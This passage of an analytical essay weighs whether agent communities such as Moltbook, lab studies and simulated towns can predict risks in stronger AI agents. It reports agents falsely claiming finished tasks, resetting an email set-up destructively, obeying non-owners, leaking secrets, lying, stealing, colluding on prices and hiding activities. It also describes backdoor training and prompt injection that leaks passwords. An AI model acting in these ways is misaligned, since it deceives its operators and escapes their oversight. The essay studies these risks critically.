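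This defence works only if the observed cases are what they seem. In the comments on Import AI, Clark's newsletter, the operator of a bot behind one of Moltbook's highly upvoted posts explained that it was a script connected to a system from mid-2024, with little conception of Moltbook and no general ability to act as an agent. The post is therefore evidence of what a language model can write, but almost no evidence of what agents choose to do. A reply, apparently from Clark, said that this changed little, because the interesting thing was a shared site where agents read and write, which would eventually lead to emergent effects. That may be true, but it is an expectation about such sites in general, and the post doesn't support it.

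Natural history is also less valuable if it only rediscovers what people already knew. Hammond and colleagues had described collusion and the other main risks almost a year before Moltbook opened. Platformer points to Act I, a 2024 project in which several bots talked with people and with one another. In one well-known episode, the bots attempted a revolution, backed out and tried to cover up the evidence. Moltbook did add some details. Chatbots were already known to draw users into vague religions about awakening and light, with the user in a central role. Alexander noted on Astral Codex Ten that agents on Moltbook produced much the same religions without a human partner, although he suspected that people were helping to keep the longest-lived religions going.

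Observers can go beyond single cases if they count behaviour and compare it with something. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) compared Moltbook's first seven weeks with six discussion boards on PTT, a large Taiwanese forum. After removing automated channels, about a fifth of the total, the researchers had 1,677,577 Moltbook posts and 1,310,100 human ones. Under a broad definition of gossip, all six boards had a higher rate than the highest estimate for Moltbook. The choice of boards favours that result, because the researchers picked busy social boards, including one called Gossiping, and compared them with almost the whole of Moltbook. The separate figures for each board show that the result doesn't depend on Gossiping alone. The Moltbook and PTT posts also differed in language and year. The study is good evidence that Moltbook had less gossip than these boards, but it doesn't show why.

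### The public dispute over what Moltbook meant

People who read the same forum reached opposite conclusions partly because they were making different kinds of claim. The Center for AI Safety treated the forum as a warning because interaction can reveal more about what each agent tends to do and can also have unpredictable results of its own. Its examples show, at most, that such behaviour can occur. Treating them as a warning about stronger agents also assumes that whatever produced the posts will still operate in those agents.

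The newsletter's most dramatic example, in which an environmentalist agent locked its owner out, may not have happened. Alexander thought it was performance art. He argued on Astral Codex Ten that it would have required far more intelligence and initiative than any other agent of its kind had shown, and he doubted that anyone would instruct an agent to save the environment. The newsletter's other examples are all things that agents wrote, not things they did to anyone.

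Campbell and Knight, writing for the AI company Scale AI, were less concerned with individual posts. They thought Moltbook posed no immediate threat, since it had no connection to weapons, infrastructure or large sums of money, but saw it as a preview of risks that arise between agents when none of them does anything wrong. In their account, each agent pursues its own aim, adapts to the others and changes the environment they all respond to. This mechanism is plausible for agents in general, but Moltbook is a weak example of it, because later studies found that its agents seldom replied to one another and changed little in response to feedback.

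Campbell and Knight also argue that risk grows faster than the number of agents because the possible interactions multiply. But the number of possible interactions is a poor guide to risk when few of them take place. The 27,269 agents that Zhang and colleagues studied could have formed about 372 million pairs. They wrote 345,580 comments, so even if every comment had connected a different pair, fewer than one pair in 1,000 would have been in contact. Agents may also have influenced others that read their posts without commenting, which the data do not include.

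MIT Technology Review dismissed the forum as theatre, and Simon Willison thought the agents were replaying science fiction. These are also claims about what caused the agents' behaviour. Fortune made the argument more precise by comparing the agents with Facebook's bargaining bots, which drifted into a private code during training because it helped them negotiate. Moltbook's agents ran on finished models that had learned mostly from human writing, and nothing they did on the site changed those models. Their requests for private channels were therefore more likely to be imitation than a solution to a problem they faced.

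That is a good reason to doubt that Moltbook's agents were discovering secrecy for themselves. They could still change, though, because an agent can write something into its memory file and act on it later while the model stays the same. Imitation can also have real consequences if the agent has access to its operator's accounts.

The claim that nothing social happened on Moltbook describes the early forum well. The Decoder summed up the work of Li and colleagues by saying that the agents talked but never listened, and reported that the agents that posted most changed their writing least. But the absence of a behavior in weak agents is little evidence about whether strong agents will show it.

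Much of the early excitement rested on poor evidence. *Welcome to Moltbook* reproduces Andrej Karpathy's much-quoted praise for agents that were organising themselves and discussing how to speak privately. According to Platformer, the screenshots he was quoting turned out to be fake. But the forum was not simply a hoax, since an agent that Alexander connected himself wrote posts much like the others. One agent can't establish how common genuine posts were, but it shows that an agent could write posts in the typical style without an elaborate deception.

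Alexander judged the site mostly fake but hoped nobody would shut it down. He argued on Astral Codex Ten that if AI systems are going to behave strangely, people should want to see it while the systems are still easy to switch off. He expected the failures to be temporary, since time horizons were then doubling about every five months. He also expected change to be sudden, because thousands of agents would attempt anything that became possible.

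The argument for watching agents early assumes that strange behaviour can occur in weak agents, for which Moltbook provides some evidence, and that the same mechanism will still be at work in strong ones, for which it provides almost none. Watching early carries little risk if the agents have little access to anything valuable, but many of Moltbook's agents could reach their operators' files and accounts. Alexander thought it more likely that a leading AI company would become alarmed and cut off OpenClaw's access to its models, or retrain them not to play such games. Retraining could make a later forum look calmer, but observers could not tell from that whether the models had become safer or had only stopped writing about plots.

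## Can an agent community serve as a model organism?

Watching a community rarely reveals why its members behave as they do. Biologists with the same problem often study a model organism, a simpler system that they think shares a mechanism with the one they want to understand. If groups of weak agents could serve as models for groups of strong ones, researchers could work out what causes a failure while it is still harmless.

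The shared mechanism can be hard to see from the outside. In 1995 biologists in Basel switched on a mouse gene for eye development in parts of fruit flies that don't normally form eyes, and the flies grew extra fly eyes there. People with a damaged copy of the corresponding human gene are often born without most of the iris. We can therefore learn something about human eyes from experiments on flies, although the two kinds of eye look nothing alike.

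Flies and mice also give researchers control. A laboratory can hold food, light and temperature constant and use inbred mice that are almost genetically identical, so a difference between two groups probably comes from the one thing the researchers changed. Fruit flies produce a new generation in about ten days, and a sceptic in another country can order the same strain and repeat the experiment.

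Even with these advantages, animal results often fail to carry over to humans. Ineichen and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, followed 367 treatments that had been tested in animals. Half reached some kind of human study, 40% reached a randomised trial, and 5% won regulatory approval. The 5% figure understates how often the animal studies were informative, since a treatment can miss approval because of cost, side effects or an unfinished trial. Where both animal and human results existed, positive findings agreed 86% of the time. Nobody can calculate equivalent figures for agent communities yet, because that would require observing the future systems they are meant to model.

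### Building a failure on purpose

*Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of a model organism to AI safety. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The failures that most worried Hubinger and colleagues, such as a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue another aim later, were hard to study because nobody had a clear example. They proposed that researchers create examples by splitting a feared disaster into parts and producing each part separately in a small, contained model. Researchers would then examine how each part arises and which remedies work.

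*Sleeper Agents* (2024), also led by Hubinger, produced the best-known early result. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Because the researchers had planted the fault, they knew exactly what a remedy should eliminate and could repeat the test on models of different sizes. For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about whether such a fault would develop on its own.

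### Where an open forum falls short

Moltbook's strongest qualification as a model organism is shared mechanism. Its agents have more in common with a company's future agents than flies have with people, since both are language models with tools and memory, often from the same developers. But agents built from the same parts can still behave as they do for different reasons. A Moltbook agent may post a manifesto because it is imitating a genre or following a line in its personality file, and neither cause need be related to why a purchasing agent might fix prices. Checking whether the mechanism is shared also runs into the extrapolator's circle, because it requires some knowledge of the stronger agents that Moltbook is supposed to help us understand.

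Researchers have almost no control over the community. Operators and the site's staff could change the agents' instructions at any time, and model providers and OpenClaw's programmers could release updates. Any of these changes could alter the community mid-study. Wilson and colleagues controlled thirteen agents of their own, but not the posts those agents read.

No one can rerun Moltbook either, because the operators' files are mostly private, developers withdraw old models, and new models may have read about the first run. Reruns matter because small accidents can have large effects when agents copy what they see. Isnād, a way of vouching for software, spread from one household's assistant in Singapore. A researcher can't tell from one run whether agents nearly always invent such a method or did so this time because of that household, but could learn this from ten reruns.

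Meta, which owns Moltbook, could fix some of this. It could, for example, hide votes from a random half of the agents and compare the two halves. But agents in each half would still read the other half's posts, so a better design would be to open twenty small, separate forums and hide votes in ten of them. That would be a controlled experiment, but it would no longer be an open hobbyist community.

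### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* studied the hobbyists' software in a laboratory. In February 2026 the researchers set up six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine, with email, long-term memory and access to Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines and edit their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make them fail.

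According to the abstract, the eleven cases include agents obeying people other than their owners, disclosing sensitive information, using computing resources without limit, and passing unsafe practices to one another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the machine showed otherwise.

The first case shows how an agent can do damage while trying to be discreet. A researcher gave Ash, an agent owned by someone else, a fictional password and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, and the researcher then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so under continued pressure it suggested resetting its whole email set-up, asked for confirmation, and went ahead. It lost access to its mail and hadn't properly checked that the secret was gone.

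A less dramatic episode may be more typical of everyday use. An agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept answering the same messages because nobody had told it when to stop. Fixing this took several days of revised instructions.

The study was designed to establish that such failures exist. Its evidence is much stronger than a Moltbook screenshot, because the researchers know who said what to whom and have published logs. It can't show how common the failures are, because twenty specialists looking for weaknesses are not a random sample of the people an agent will meet, and the researchers selected the cases they describe.

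The study also provides weak evidence about causes. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and shared one Discord server, while the two that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 were on another server with a different owner. A difference between the two groups could come from the model, the owner or the other members of the server. Conditions also changed partway through, when an OpenClaw upgrade on 10 February repaired the agents' scheduled tasks. The set-up went against OpenClaw's security advice that the software is not meant for several users and that strangers should not have direct access to an agent.

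Some of the cases do not involve multi-agent risk. Ash's reset involved one agent and the people around it, so testing Ash alone could have revealed the problem. The cases in which one agent passed an unsafe practice to another are closer to what a model organism of multi-agent risk would need to reproduce.

### Fifteen scenarios, changing only the interaction

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, came much closer to the biologists' method. They designed 15 scenarios, each with fixed rules, a task for the agents and a predefined measure of failure, and ran every condition several times. Between conditions they kept roles, prompts and objectives the same and changed only some feature of the interaction, such as who could talk to whom, whether one agent appeared to have authority, or what the agents stood to gain.

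Five scenarios concern agents that exploit incentives, two concern groups that reach bad decisions, and five concern groups that fail to adapt when instructions are unclear or circumstances change. The other three cover competition for resources, hidden messages, and meaning that shifts as agents pass information along a chain.

In one scenario, agents compete for a small supply of cheap computing time. An agent can pay a fee to guarantee its job a better place in the queue. The researchers vary the fee and record how often a few agents capture the cheap supply and leave others with slow or unaffordable service. This resembles giving groups of mice different doses of a drug. If monopolies become more or less common as the fee changes, and nothing else does, the fee is the likely cause.

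Several findings would have been very hard to get from a forum. Sellers with no explicit way to coordinate sometimes ended up keeping prices high together. Telling agents to behave fairly or avoid collusion often failed to stop exploitation when it still benefited them and nothing in the environment prevented it. In group discussions, the majority could prevail even when the moderator initially disagreed. Groups did worst when their instructions were moderately ambiguous. They followed clear instructions and organised themselves when instructions were very vague, but partial instructions interfered with their attempts to adapt. Seeing that pattern requires giving similar groups the same work with instructions at several levels of ambiguity.

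Huang and colleagues say that the failures arise frequently, not as rare or pathological cases. That claim is about their scenarios, in which they wrote the rules that made collusion or monopoly profitable. A real market may offer that opportunity less often, or far more often. The result also depends heavily on how failure is measured. Sellers may keep prices high because they are responding to one another, or because the model tends to set high prices regardless of its competitors. Pairing a seller with a simple program that ignores its prices would help to distinguish these explanations.

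They also describe the risks as failures that nobody could predict from a single agent. This is convincing for tacit collusion, which needs at least two sellers, but less so for agents sticking to outdated instructions, since a researcher could test that with one agent.

### Ten agents in a simulated town

The fifteen scenarios consist of set tasks, whereas Moltbook's agents could post whatever they liked for months. Emergence World, the simulation in which agents coined expressions such as "cold hands", falls between the two. Its first study, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), ran five copies of a town for 15 days with ten agents in each. The agents had more than 120 tools, could vote on laws, and had to earn energy to stay alive. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth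 used all four models.

The table draws on the paper and Emergence AI's own account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. Crimes are completed punches, thefts and arson attacks. Deceptions are lies that the researchers confirmed against the town's records.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead after about 4 days) | 183 | 4 |
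| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 | 12 |

The totals are easy to misread because some towns lasted much longer than others. Gemini's town had nearly four times as many crimes as Grok's, but both averaged about 46 a day while they lasted. Claude's town had the most confirmed deceptions, mostly agents begging for credits while hiding the ones they had. Its rate was 0.12 per agent per day over 150 agent-days, compared with at least 0.10 for Grok's agents before they died out. GPT-5-mini's low crime count is not evidence of good character, because its agents failed to keep themselves alive.

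Emergence AI reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. Neither document explains the difference.

One of the study's strengths is that the researchers checked the deceptions a language model had flagged. Of 28 possible deceptions in the mixed town, they could confirm only 12. Seven were false alarms, including true reports of theft that the model had labelled as made up, and the researchers could not check the other nine. Agents in Grok's town made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the researchers could confirm only two completed trades across all five towns, and in one of those the recipient returned the money. Anyone who counted suspicious messages, as observers of Moltbook often had to, would have greatly overestimated what the agents did.

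Akkil and colleagues' boldest conclusion, drawn from the mixed town, is that an agent's safety depends partly on its neighbours. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in the all-Grok town but 0.4% in the mixed one. The researchers attribute the difference to the influence of a "low-violation majority", although elsewhere they call the same population a "high-violation majority". The first description fits better, since two Gemini agents committed 91% of the mixed town's crimes. But the Grok agents may not have absorbed their neighbours' norms. In the all-Grok town, each had nine neighbours that might attack it first, so some of the violence could have been retaliation.

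The company also says that peaceful Claude agents took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town. This claim is based on three crimes in 8,168 actions, all committed by one of the two Claude agents. At that rate, ten equally active agents would have committed about fifteen crimes in their own town, but they committed none. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference if the three crimes were independent, but they could have been parts of a single quarrel.

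More runs would settle much of the uncertainty about these results. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and say the broad outcome was consistent, but they report detailed figures for only one run of each. They controlled the comparison by keeping roles and rules the same while changing the model between towns. They also chose cheaper models over each company's best, so the results may not hold even for stronger models of the same period. They present their observations as illustrations, not as causal claims about the models.

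A second round in September added deliberate shocks, such as phishing attacks and false information. 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, describes seven identical worlds that ran for 16 days on different models. Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, reports eight simulations. In one staged scenario, agents believed false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" a fellow agent. The researchers also say that agents tried to hide their activities and developed a language that human observers struggled to understand.

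The vote is the more useful result because the researchers knew which information was false and could trace it from agent to agent. Without matching, undisturbed worlds for comparison, it is harder to tell whether the shocks caused the concealment. The unfamiliar language may have been ordinary jargon, like that of the earlier towns.

### A ceiling on the evidence

A controlled experiment can produce findings that do not hold elsewhere. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) examined how far laboratory findings on dangerous AI behaviour can be trusted outside the laboratory. It rated 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Researchers test nearly all of these properties in one agent at a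 time.

Three of the authors scored each study as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" on construct validity, external validity and content validity (whether a test covers the whole property). No study achieved high external validity. The authors judged the evidence "weakly plausible" for six of the eight properties. The evidence on self-copying was too contradictory to support either side, and the evidence on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, leaned slightly against it. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities.

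The studies had problems beyond external validity. Under the review's rules, a study could earn the top label with only a "caution" on external validity if it scored "reasonable" on the other two measures, but no study that found a dangerous property met that standard. The ratings also have weaknesses. The authors chose studies partly for their influence, and the raters saw some of the same AI-generated criticisms. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the review provides little evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026.

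Uuk and colleagues argue that responsible researchers may be unable to achieve high external validity when studying the most dangerous properties. A fully realistic test of self-copying, for example, would give a model real servers and a real chance to escape its developer's control, so making the test more realistic would bring it closer to causing the accident it was meant to study. Biologists studying aflatoxin faced a similar limit, but they could compare their rats with existing human cases.

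If researchers can't responsibly produce strong evidence of a hazard, the lack of such evidence isn't reassuring, because it would be missing whether or not the hazard were real. This applies to groups of agents too. Researchers can watch agents in a simulated town vote on false information, but no responsible team would connect that town to a power station to see what happens.

Studies of milder hazards can achieve much higher external validity. Researchers could let agents trade with small sums of real money, or have several agents share an office's less important files, and accept the occasional loss. Better experiments could therefore improve the weak external validity of studies of price-fixing or conformity, which is mainly due to cost and effort.

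Hobbyists and companies don't work under a research ethics board. Someone who gives an agent access to a bank account and lets strangers talk to it is running a test that a university would probably refuse to approve. Open communities can therefore produce evidence from real accounts and real losses that laboratories can't, but the tests are uncontrolled and the evidence arrives only after people have taken the risk. Uuk and colleagues recommend that developers monitor AI systems after release and report incidents, but warn that people may fail to notice the worst incidents or be unable to reverse them.

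An agent community also has to be realistic in the ways that matter for the future system it is meant to model. Moltbook had real operators and real accounts, which makes it more natural than any simulated town, but it is still a forum from early 2026. A controlled market with three agents may resemble a future network of trading agents more closely than a forum with 200,000 agents does.

Researchers could measure how well their small groups of agents predict the behavior of larger or stronger groups, much as Ineichen and colleagues did for animals. They could take, say, fifty effects found in groups of current agents, record which they expect to persist, and rerun the experiments when the next models appear. AI companies could do this soonest because they have new models before anyone else. Some already study groups of agents, as in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent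 systems* (2026). If only ten of the fifty effects persisted, a new finding in weak agents would deserve much less weight than if forty did.

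## How well did early online communities predict what came later?

It will take years to find out which effects seen in groups of current agents persist in stronger ones. The early internet is old enough that we can already compare its first communities with what came later. Their members were mostly students, researchers and hobbyists, and several problems that later became widespread appeared among them first. If those small, unusual communities gave useful warnings, agent forums might too. Whether the early communities did so depends on what people concluded from them at the time and whether those conclusions were right.

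### The Morris worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. On 2 November 1988, Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one onto an internet of about 60,000 machines. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), Spafford cites estimates that it reached 3,000 to 6,000 of them.

The worm could break into a machine in several ways. A program that reported who was logged in set aside 512 bytes for incoming text but never checked the length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the excess overwrote the part of memory that determined what the computer did next. The standard mail program had a testing option that accepted commands in place of an address, and many sites had left it switched on. The worm also guessed passwords and exploited lists of machines that let one another's users log in without a password. It had no code for damaging files, but so many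 copies piled up on each machine that some machines stopped working.

Spafford, who helped fight the worm, wrote in 1989 that it might lead to new laws, safer products and more careful users, or to no significant change. This forecast allowed for almost any outcome, so it could hardly have been wrong. In 2003, Spafford found the same three weaknesses (misplaced trust, unchecked input and unsafe default settings) still widespread and in some ways worse. Unchecked input of the kind the worm had used accounted for more than a quarter of newly reported flaws.

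The worm showed what kind of weakness the internet had, but not how much harm that weakness would later do. By 2003 single incidents had hit hundreds of thousands of machines, with some damage estimates in the billions of dollars. Spafford attributes part of the change to differences in the machines and the people running them. In 1988 a variety of operating systems kept the worm to at most a tenth of machines, and most of the people running the machines were professionals. Fifteen years later the machines were much more alike, and most of their owners had little training. A forecast of later outbreaks based on the 1988 infection rate would have been far too low. A network of agents that all run on one model would be closer to the internet of 2003 than to that of 1988.

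### Spam on Usenet

Usenet, which began in 1980, was a decentralised collection of discussion boards called newsgroups. Its users disapproved of posting one message, even a relevant one, to many groups (Techdirt, *Talking With The Inventor Of Spam*, 2002). In January 1994 someone sent every newsgroup a warning that Jesus was coming soon, according to an Internet Society timeline (2017). Three months later two immigration lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their help with the US green card lottery. They had hired a programmer to write a script that posted the advertisement to 5,500 newsgroups (Techdirt, *Content Moderation Case Study*).

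Users treated the advertisement as an outrageous breach of manners. Eight years later, Canter still called it a very effective way to advertise, and his view was the better guide to what followed. By 1997 the US Federal Trade Commission was holding hearings on spam, and someone had hijacked a mail server for the first time. In 2003 Spafford saw signs that spammers were writing viruses to take over strangers' computers and send messages from them.

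The incentive behind the advertisement did not depend on Usenet being small, and a larger audience strengthened that incentive. Each extra post cost almost nothing, a few customers could pay for all of them, and the lawyers didn't need the other users' approval.

Usenet ran for fourteen years before mass commercial spam arrived, whereas token-minting commands flooded Moltbook within weeks. Usenet's history explains the flood on Moltbook and suggests that larger agent networks will attract the same abuse unless posting costs more or filters work better.

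### LambdaMOO

Pavel Curtis, a researcher at Xerox, opened LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world, to the public in 1991. Users typed commands to move characters around a mansion, and could program new objects for it. The administrators, called wizards, grew tired of settling quarrels. In December 1992 they announced that they would act only as technicians and leave social decisions to the users.

The following March, a user whose character was called Mr. Bungle ran a program that could attribute actions to other people's characters. He used it to describe sexual assaults on two of them in the mansion's busiest room. According to Julian Dibbell's *A Rape in Cyberspace* (1993), published in The Village Voice, as many as 50 users wanted his account deleted, but no rule covered what he had done and nobody had the authority to decide. About 30 people met to discuss it but reached no decision, and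 a wizard then deleted the account anyway.

Curtis responded by creating petitions and ballots whose results would bind the wizards. A petition went to a vote once its signatures equalled 5% of the average turnout, and it needed a two-to-one majority to pass, according to Stanford University's *The Government of LambdaMoo*. Within eight months, users had held a dozen ballots and gained an arbitration system and a command for ejecting disruptive guests. Meanwhile, Mr. Bungle's owner had got a new internet account and returned under another name.

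Dibbell credited the affair with creating whatever civil society LambdaMOO had, though he rightly doubted that its foundations were solid. 50 Years of Text Games' *LambdaMOO* describes increasingly bitter politics that drove away many core members. Ballots on a constitution and a bill of rights failed, and on 16 May 1996 the wizards took back control, according to a history from Stanford University. In their announcement, which a user later reposted on a forum as *Shutdown-petition*, they called separating technical from social decisions "an impossible ideal".

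The case supports predicting that people will demand rules after someone is harmed, and that bans will be hard to enforce when new identities are easy to create. It gives much less support to predicting that a community's early institutions will last. The community had a working democracy at the end of 1993, but it was gone less than three years later. The evidence that Moltbook's agents developed governance within days is far weaker than the evidence for that democracy, because the agents had no vote that could bind the site's staff.

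### Axelrod's tournament

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a contest that bears more directly on AI agents, because the players were programs. They played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always scores higher in a single round, but over many rounds players can reward cooperation and punish defection.

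Tit for tat won Axelrod's first tournament against 13 other submitted programs. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries, including from readers of computer hobbyist magazines. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) points out that the 62 entrants could learn from the first tournament, yet tit for tat won again. Axelrod concluded that a successful strategy should never defect first, should retaliate and forgive, should not try to beat its opponent, and should be simple.

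*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reran the contest 25,000 times on modern computers, using the surviving code. Tit for tat won about 63% of the repeats. A more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won about 31%, so with different luck Axelrod might have announced a different winner.

The mix of entries also favoured tit for tat. Programs cooperated 75% of the time on average, partly because many entrants had designed theirs to cooperate with strategies like the previous winner. When Knight and colleagues added up to four newer strategies, tit for tat remained the most likely winner. Among 272 strategies, it was no longer near the top. The best of the original entries was Borufsen's, in 16th place, and computers had developed eleven of the fifteen strategies above it through training.

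Mistakes are a particular problem for tit for tat. Suppose two copies are cooperating and one defects by mistake. The other copies the defection in the next round, while the first goes back to cooperating, and they continue to alternate in this way. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another mistake, which may restore cooperation or leave both defecting for 1 point each. When Knight and colleagues gave every move in the original field a 1% chance of going wrong, Borufsen's program came tenth and tit for tat finished below it. This test is a little unfair to the entrants, who might have prepared for mistakes if the rules had included them.

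Even without new players or mistakes, the winner of Axelrod's tournament depended on how he kept score. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) used the scores from the first tournament to simulate a contest with preliminary groups and a final. Tit for tat won in only 11% of the 756,756 possible groupings. It came last when programs were ranked by matches won, because a program that defects only in reply can never outscore its opponent.

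| Axelrod's lesson | How it has held up |
|---|---|
| Don't defect first | Well, if mistakes are rare or matches are long. The eight programs that followed this rule won 99.7% of the simulated contests by Rapoport and colleagues |
| Retaliate | Well, especially in short matches |
| Forgive | Well, and generosity matters more when mistakes happen |
| Don't try to beat the opponent | Poorly. A little envy helps |
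| Be simple | Poorly. Most of the top strategies in the largest field are complex |

The general lessons about reciprocity have held up better than the famous result. Some of the hobbyists' complicated programs, which had looked over-engineered in 1980, also did well in a harsher setting. One of the original entries came third in the field of 272 strategies with a 5% chance of mistakes. A behaviour that fails in today's agent communities could also succeed among different agents.

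### Corrupted Blood

In September 2005, an update to the online game World of Warcraft introduced a monster that infected players' characters with a contagious disease called Corrupted Blood. The designers meant the disease to stay in the monster's lair, but players could teleport to crowded cities while infected, and their animal companions carried it too. Computer-controlled shopkeepers and soldiers caught it and were too strong to die, so they kept infecting passers-by. The game's publisher, Blizzard, tried a quarantine, and when that failed, it reset the servers.

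*The untapped potential of virtual game worlds* (Lofgren and Fefferman, 2007) proposed using such games to study epidemics. Computer models rely on assumptions about how people will behave in an outbreak, and researchers can't ethically start a real one to test them. In a game, they could choose how the disease spread, record what people did, and repeat the outbreak on another server. They might also see behavior they had not thought to include in a model. During Corrupted Blood, some players rushed to heal the sick, which may have prolonged the outbreak by keeping infectious characters alive.

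Critics doubted that players would behave as they would in real danger. Edward Castronova, who studies virtual worlds, told Nautilus in *How World of Warcraft Might Help Head Off the Next Pandemic* (2014) that losing a character is more like losing a pet than dying. Jeremy Bailenson of Stanford University thought instinctive reactions carry over from games to life more reliably than considered decisions, and he counted concern for a character's survival as instinctive. The disease was also unrealistic because it infected everyone who came close enough.

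Lofgren and Fefferman acknowledged that researchers would have to check any results against real outbreaks. They couldn't do much with the in-game outbreak because Blizzard had not recorded where players went or what they did. The two had to rely on forum posts and videos, which favour memorable behaviour much as screenshots of Moltbook do.

The outbreak still influenced their work. They had seen players enter infected areas out of curiosity, which their models had never included, and others spread the disease for fun. Lofgren later built models of hospital infections in which doctors and nurses sometimes forget to wash their hands. The game had shown which behaviours a model might be missing, but not how common they would be in a real epidemic. In 2014 Nautilus reported that the two researchers still hoped for controlled outbreaks.

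### The bots that were said to have invented a language

Facebook's bargaining bots caused a scare in 2017, when the Telegraph ran a headline saying that Facebook had shut them down after they invented their own language. The bots were negotiating over books, hats and balls, and had no incentive to keep to English. For example, "I i can i i i everything else" meant roughly "I'll have three, and you have everything else".

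Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, explains that the Facebook researchers changed their bots' settings and continued the work because they wanted bots that could bargain with people. They did not shut the bots down out of fear. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the reaction to Moltbook the "same movie" and pointed out that Moltbook's agents had probably been trained on accounts of the 2017 episode. Their posts about secret languages may partly repeat the earlier scare.

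The newspapers were wrong in 2017 about the shutdown and the danger, but the bots had drifted away from English. Other researchers have repeatedly found that agents trained to cooperate develop their own ways of communicating. Kahn therefore thinks future agents might do the same if they keep learning from their interactions with one another.

### What the record supports

Across these cases, people were better at recognising a type of problem than at predicting how large it would become or what would solve it. Unchecked input and unsolicited advertising both outlasted the networks where people first noticed them. Most of the failed predictions were about particular outcomes, such as which strategy would win or who would govern a virtual world. By that standard, Moltbook is better evidence that people will use agents to flood shared spaces with promotions than that agents will found lasting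 religions. We can infer very little from it about how often either will happen elsewhere.

Even this pattern is uncertain, because all six cases are famous, five of them partly for what came afterwards. Suppose 1,000 strange incidents occurred on early networks and 20 of them foreshadowed something important. A history that covered only those 20 would make it seem that strange incidents are always warnings, when only 2% were. Including one false alarm makes the selection less one-sided, but we still can't estimate the rate from these cases.

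A fairer test would start from what people feared before they knew the outcome. Old Usenet posts survive in archives, so researchers could draw a random sample of warnings from, say, 1990 and have people score each one as right, wrong or too vague to judge. Spafford's 1989 forecast would probably be too vague to judge. The researchers would also need to list the major later problems that nobody on Usenet had warned about. For example, Usenet had no central feed, so its users couldn't see what happens when a company ranks posts to hold people's attention.

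### Forum users stayed human

The most important difference between the early internet and agent communities is that the internet's users were still human as it grew. Newcomers were less expert than the people they joined, but just as capable of greed, spite and curiosity. Curtis explained the recurring troubles of online communities by saying that whenever people get a new means of communication, "we see human nature happen again." Because human nature stayed the same, people could learn something about a network of millions from a quarrel among a few thousand users.

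Agents are not constant in this way. A developer can train a new model to ignore advertisements, or accidentally make it more obedient to strangers, and every agent that switches to the model changes at once. The next generation of agents may therefore not behave like the last, even though Moltbook's overall activity resembles that of human forums in several statistical respects. Axelrod's tournament is the closest historical case, because later researchers could replace the players with better ones. When they did, the original winner no longer came first, but reciprocity was still valuable.

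The analogy is therefore stronger for the people behind the agents than for the agents themselves. Operators who promote tokens, register many accounts or provoke their agents for attention have the same motives as earlier internet users. Better models won't remove those motives and may make them easier to act on. The history of human forums is almost no help in predicting whether behaviour that comes from the model, such as inventing a religion or copying what another agent has just written, will persist or change.

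Some weaknesses could persist even as the agents improve. Programmers knew about unchecked input for decades but kept shipping software with it, because the unsafe routines were convenient and part of a standard library. If agents' tendency to obey instructions hidden in a stranger's text comes from something equally basic in how language models work, it could also persist through many generations of models.

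## Do the security failures carry over?

Some security researchers thought people were paying attention to the wrong part of Moltbook. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) quotes George Chalhoub, a professor at University College London, who considered the agents' conversations mostly performance but called the site "a live demo of everything security researchers have warned about".

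On this view, the weakness lies in how people build and connect agents, so it should persist even when agents are less clumsy than they were in early 2026. Simon Willison calls it a "lethal trifecta" when an agent can see private data, reads text from strangers, and can send messages out. Such an agent is exposed to prompt injection, in which it follows instructions contained in text it should treat only as data. One malicious post could make it leak its operator's passwords, even if the agent has no hostile aims.

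Security evidence from Moltbook also holds up better than most other evidence from the site when people secretly wrote the posts. A human-written manifesto tells us little about agents, but *When Agents Talk* points out that a malicious instruction is dangerous whoever wrote it. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, researcher Michael Riegler says people had instructed the most manipulative accounts to behave that way.

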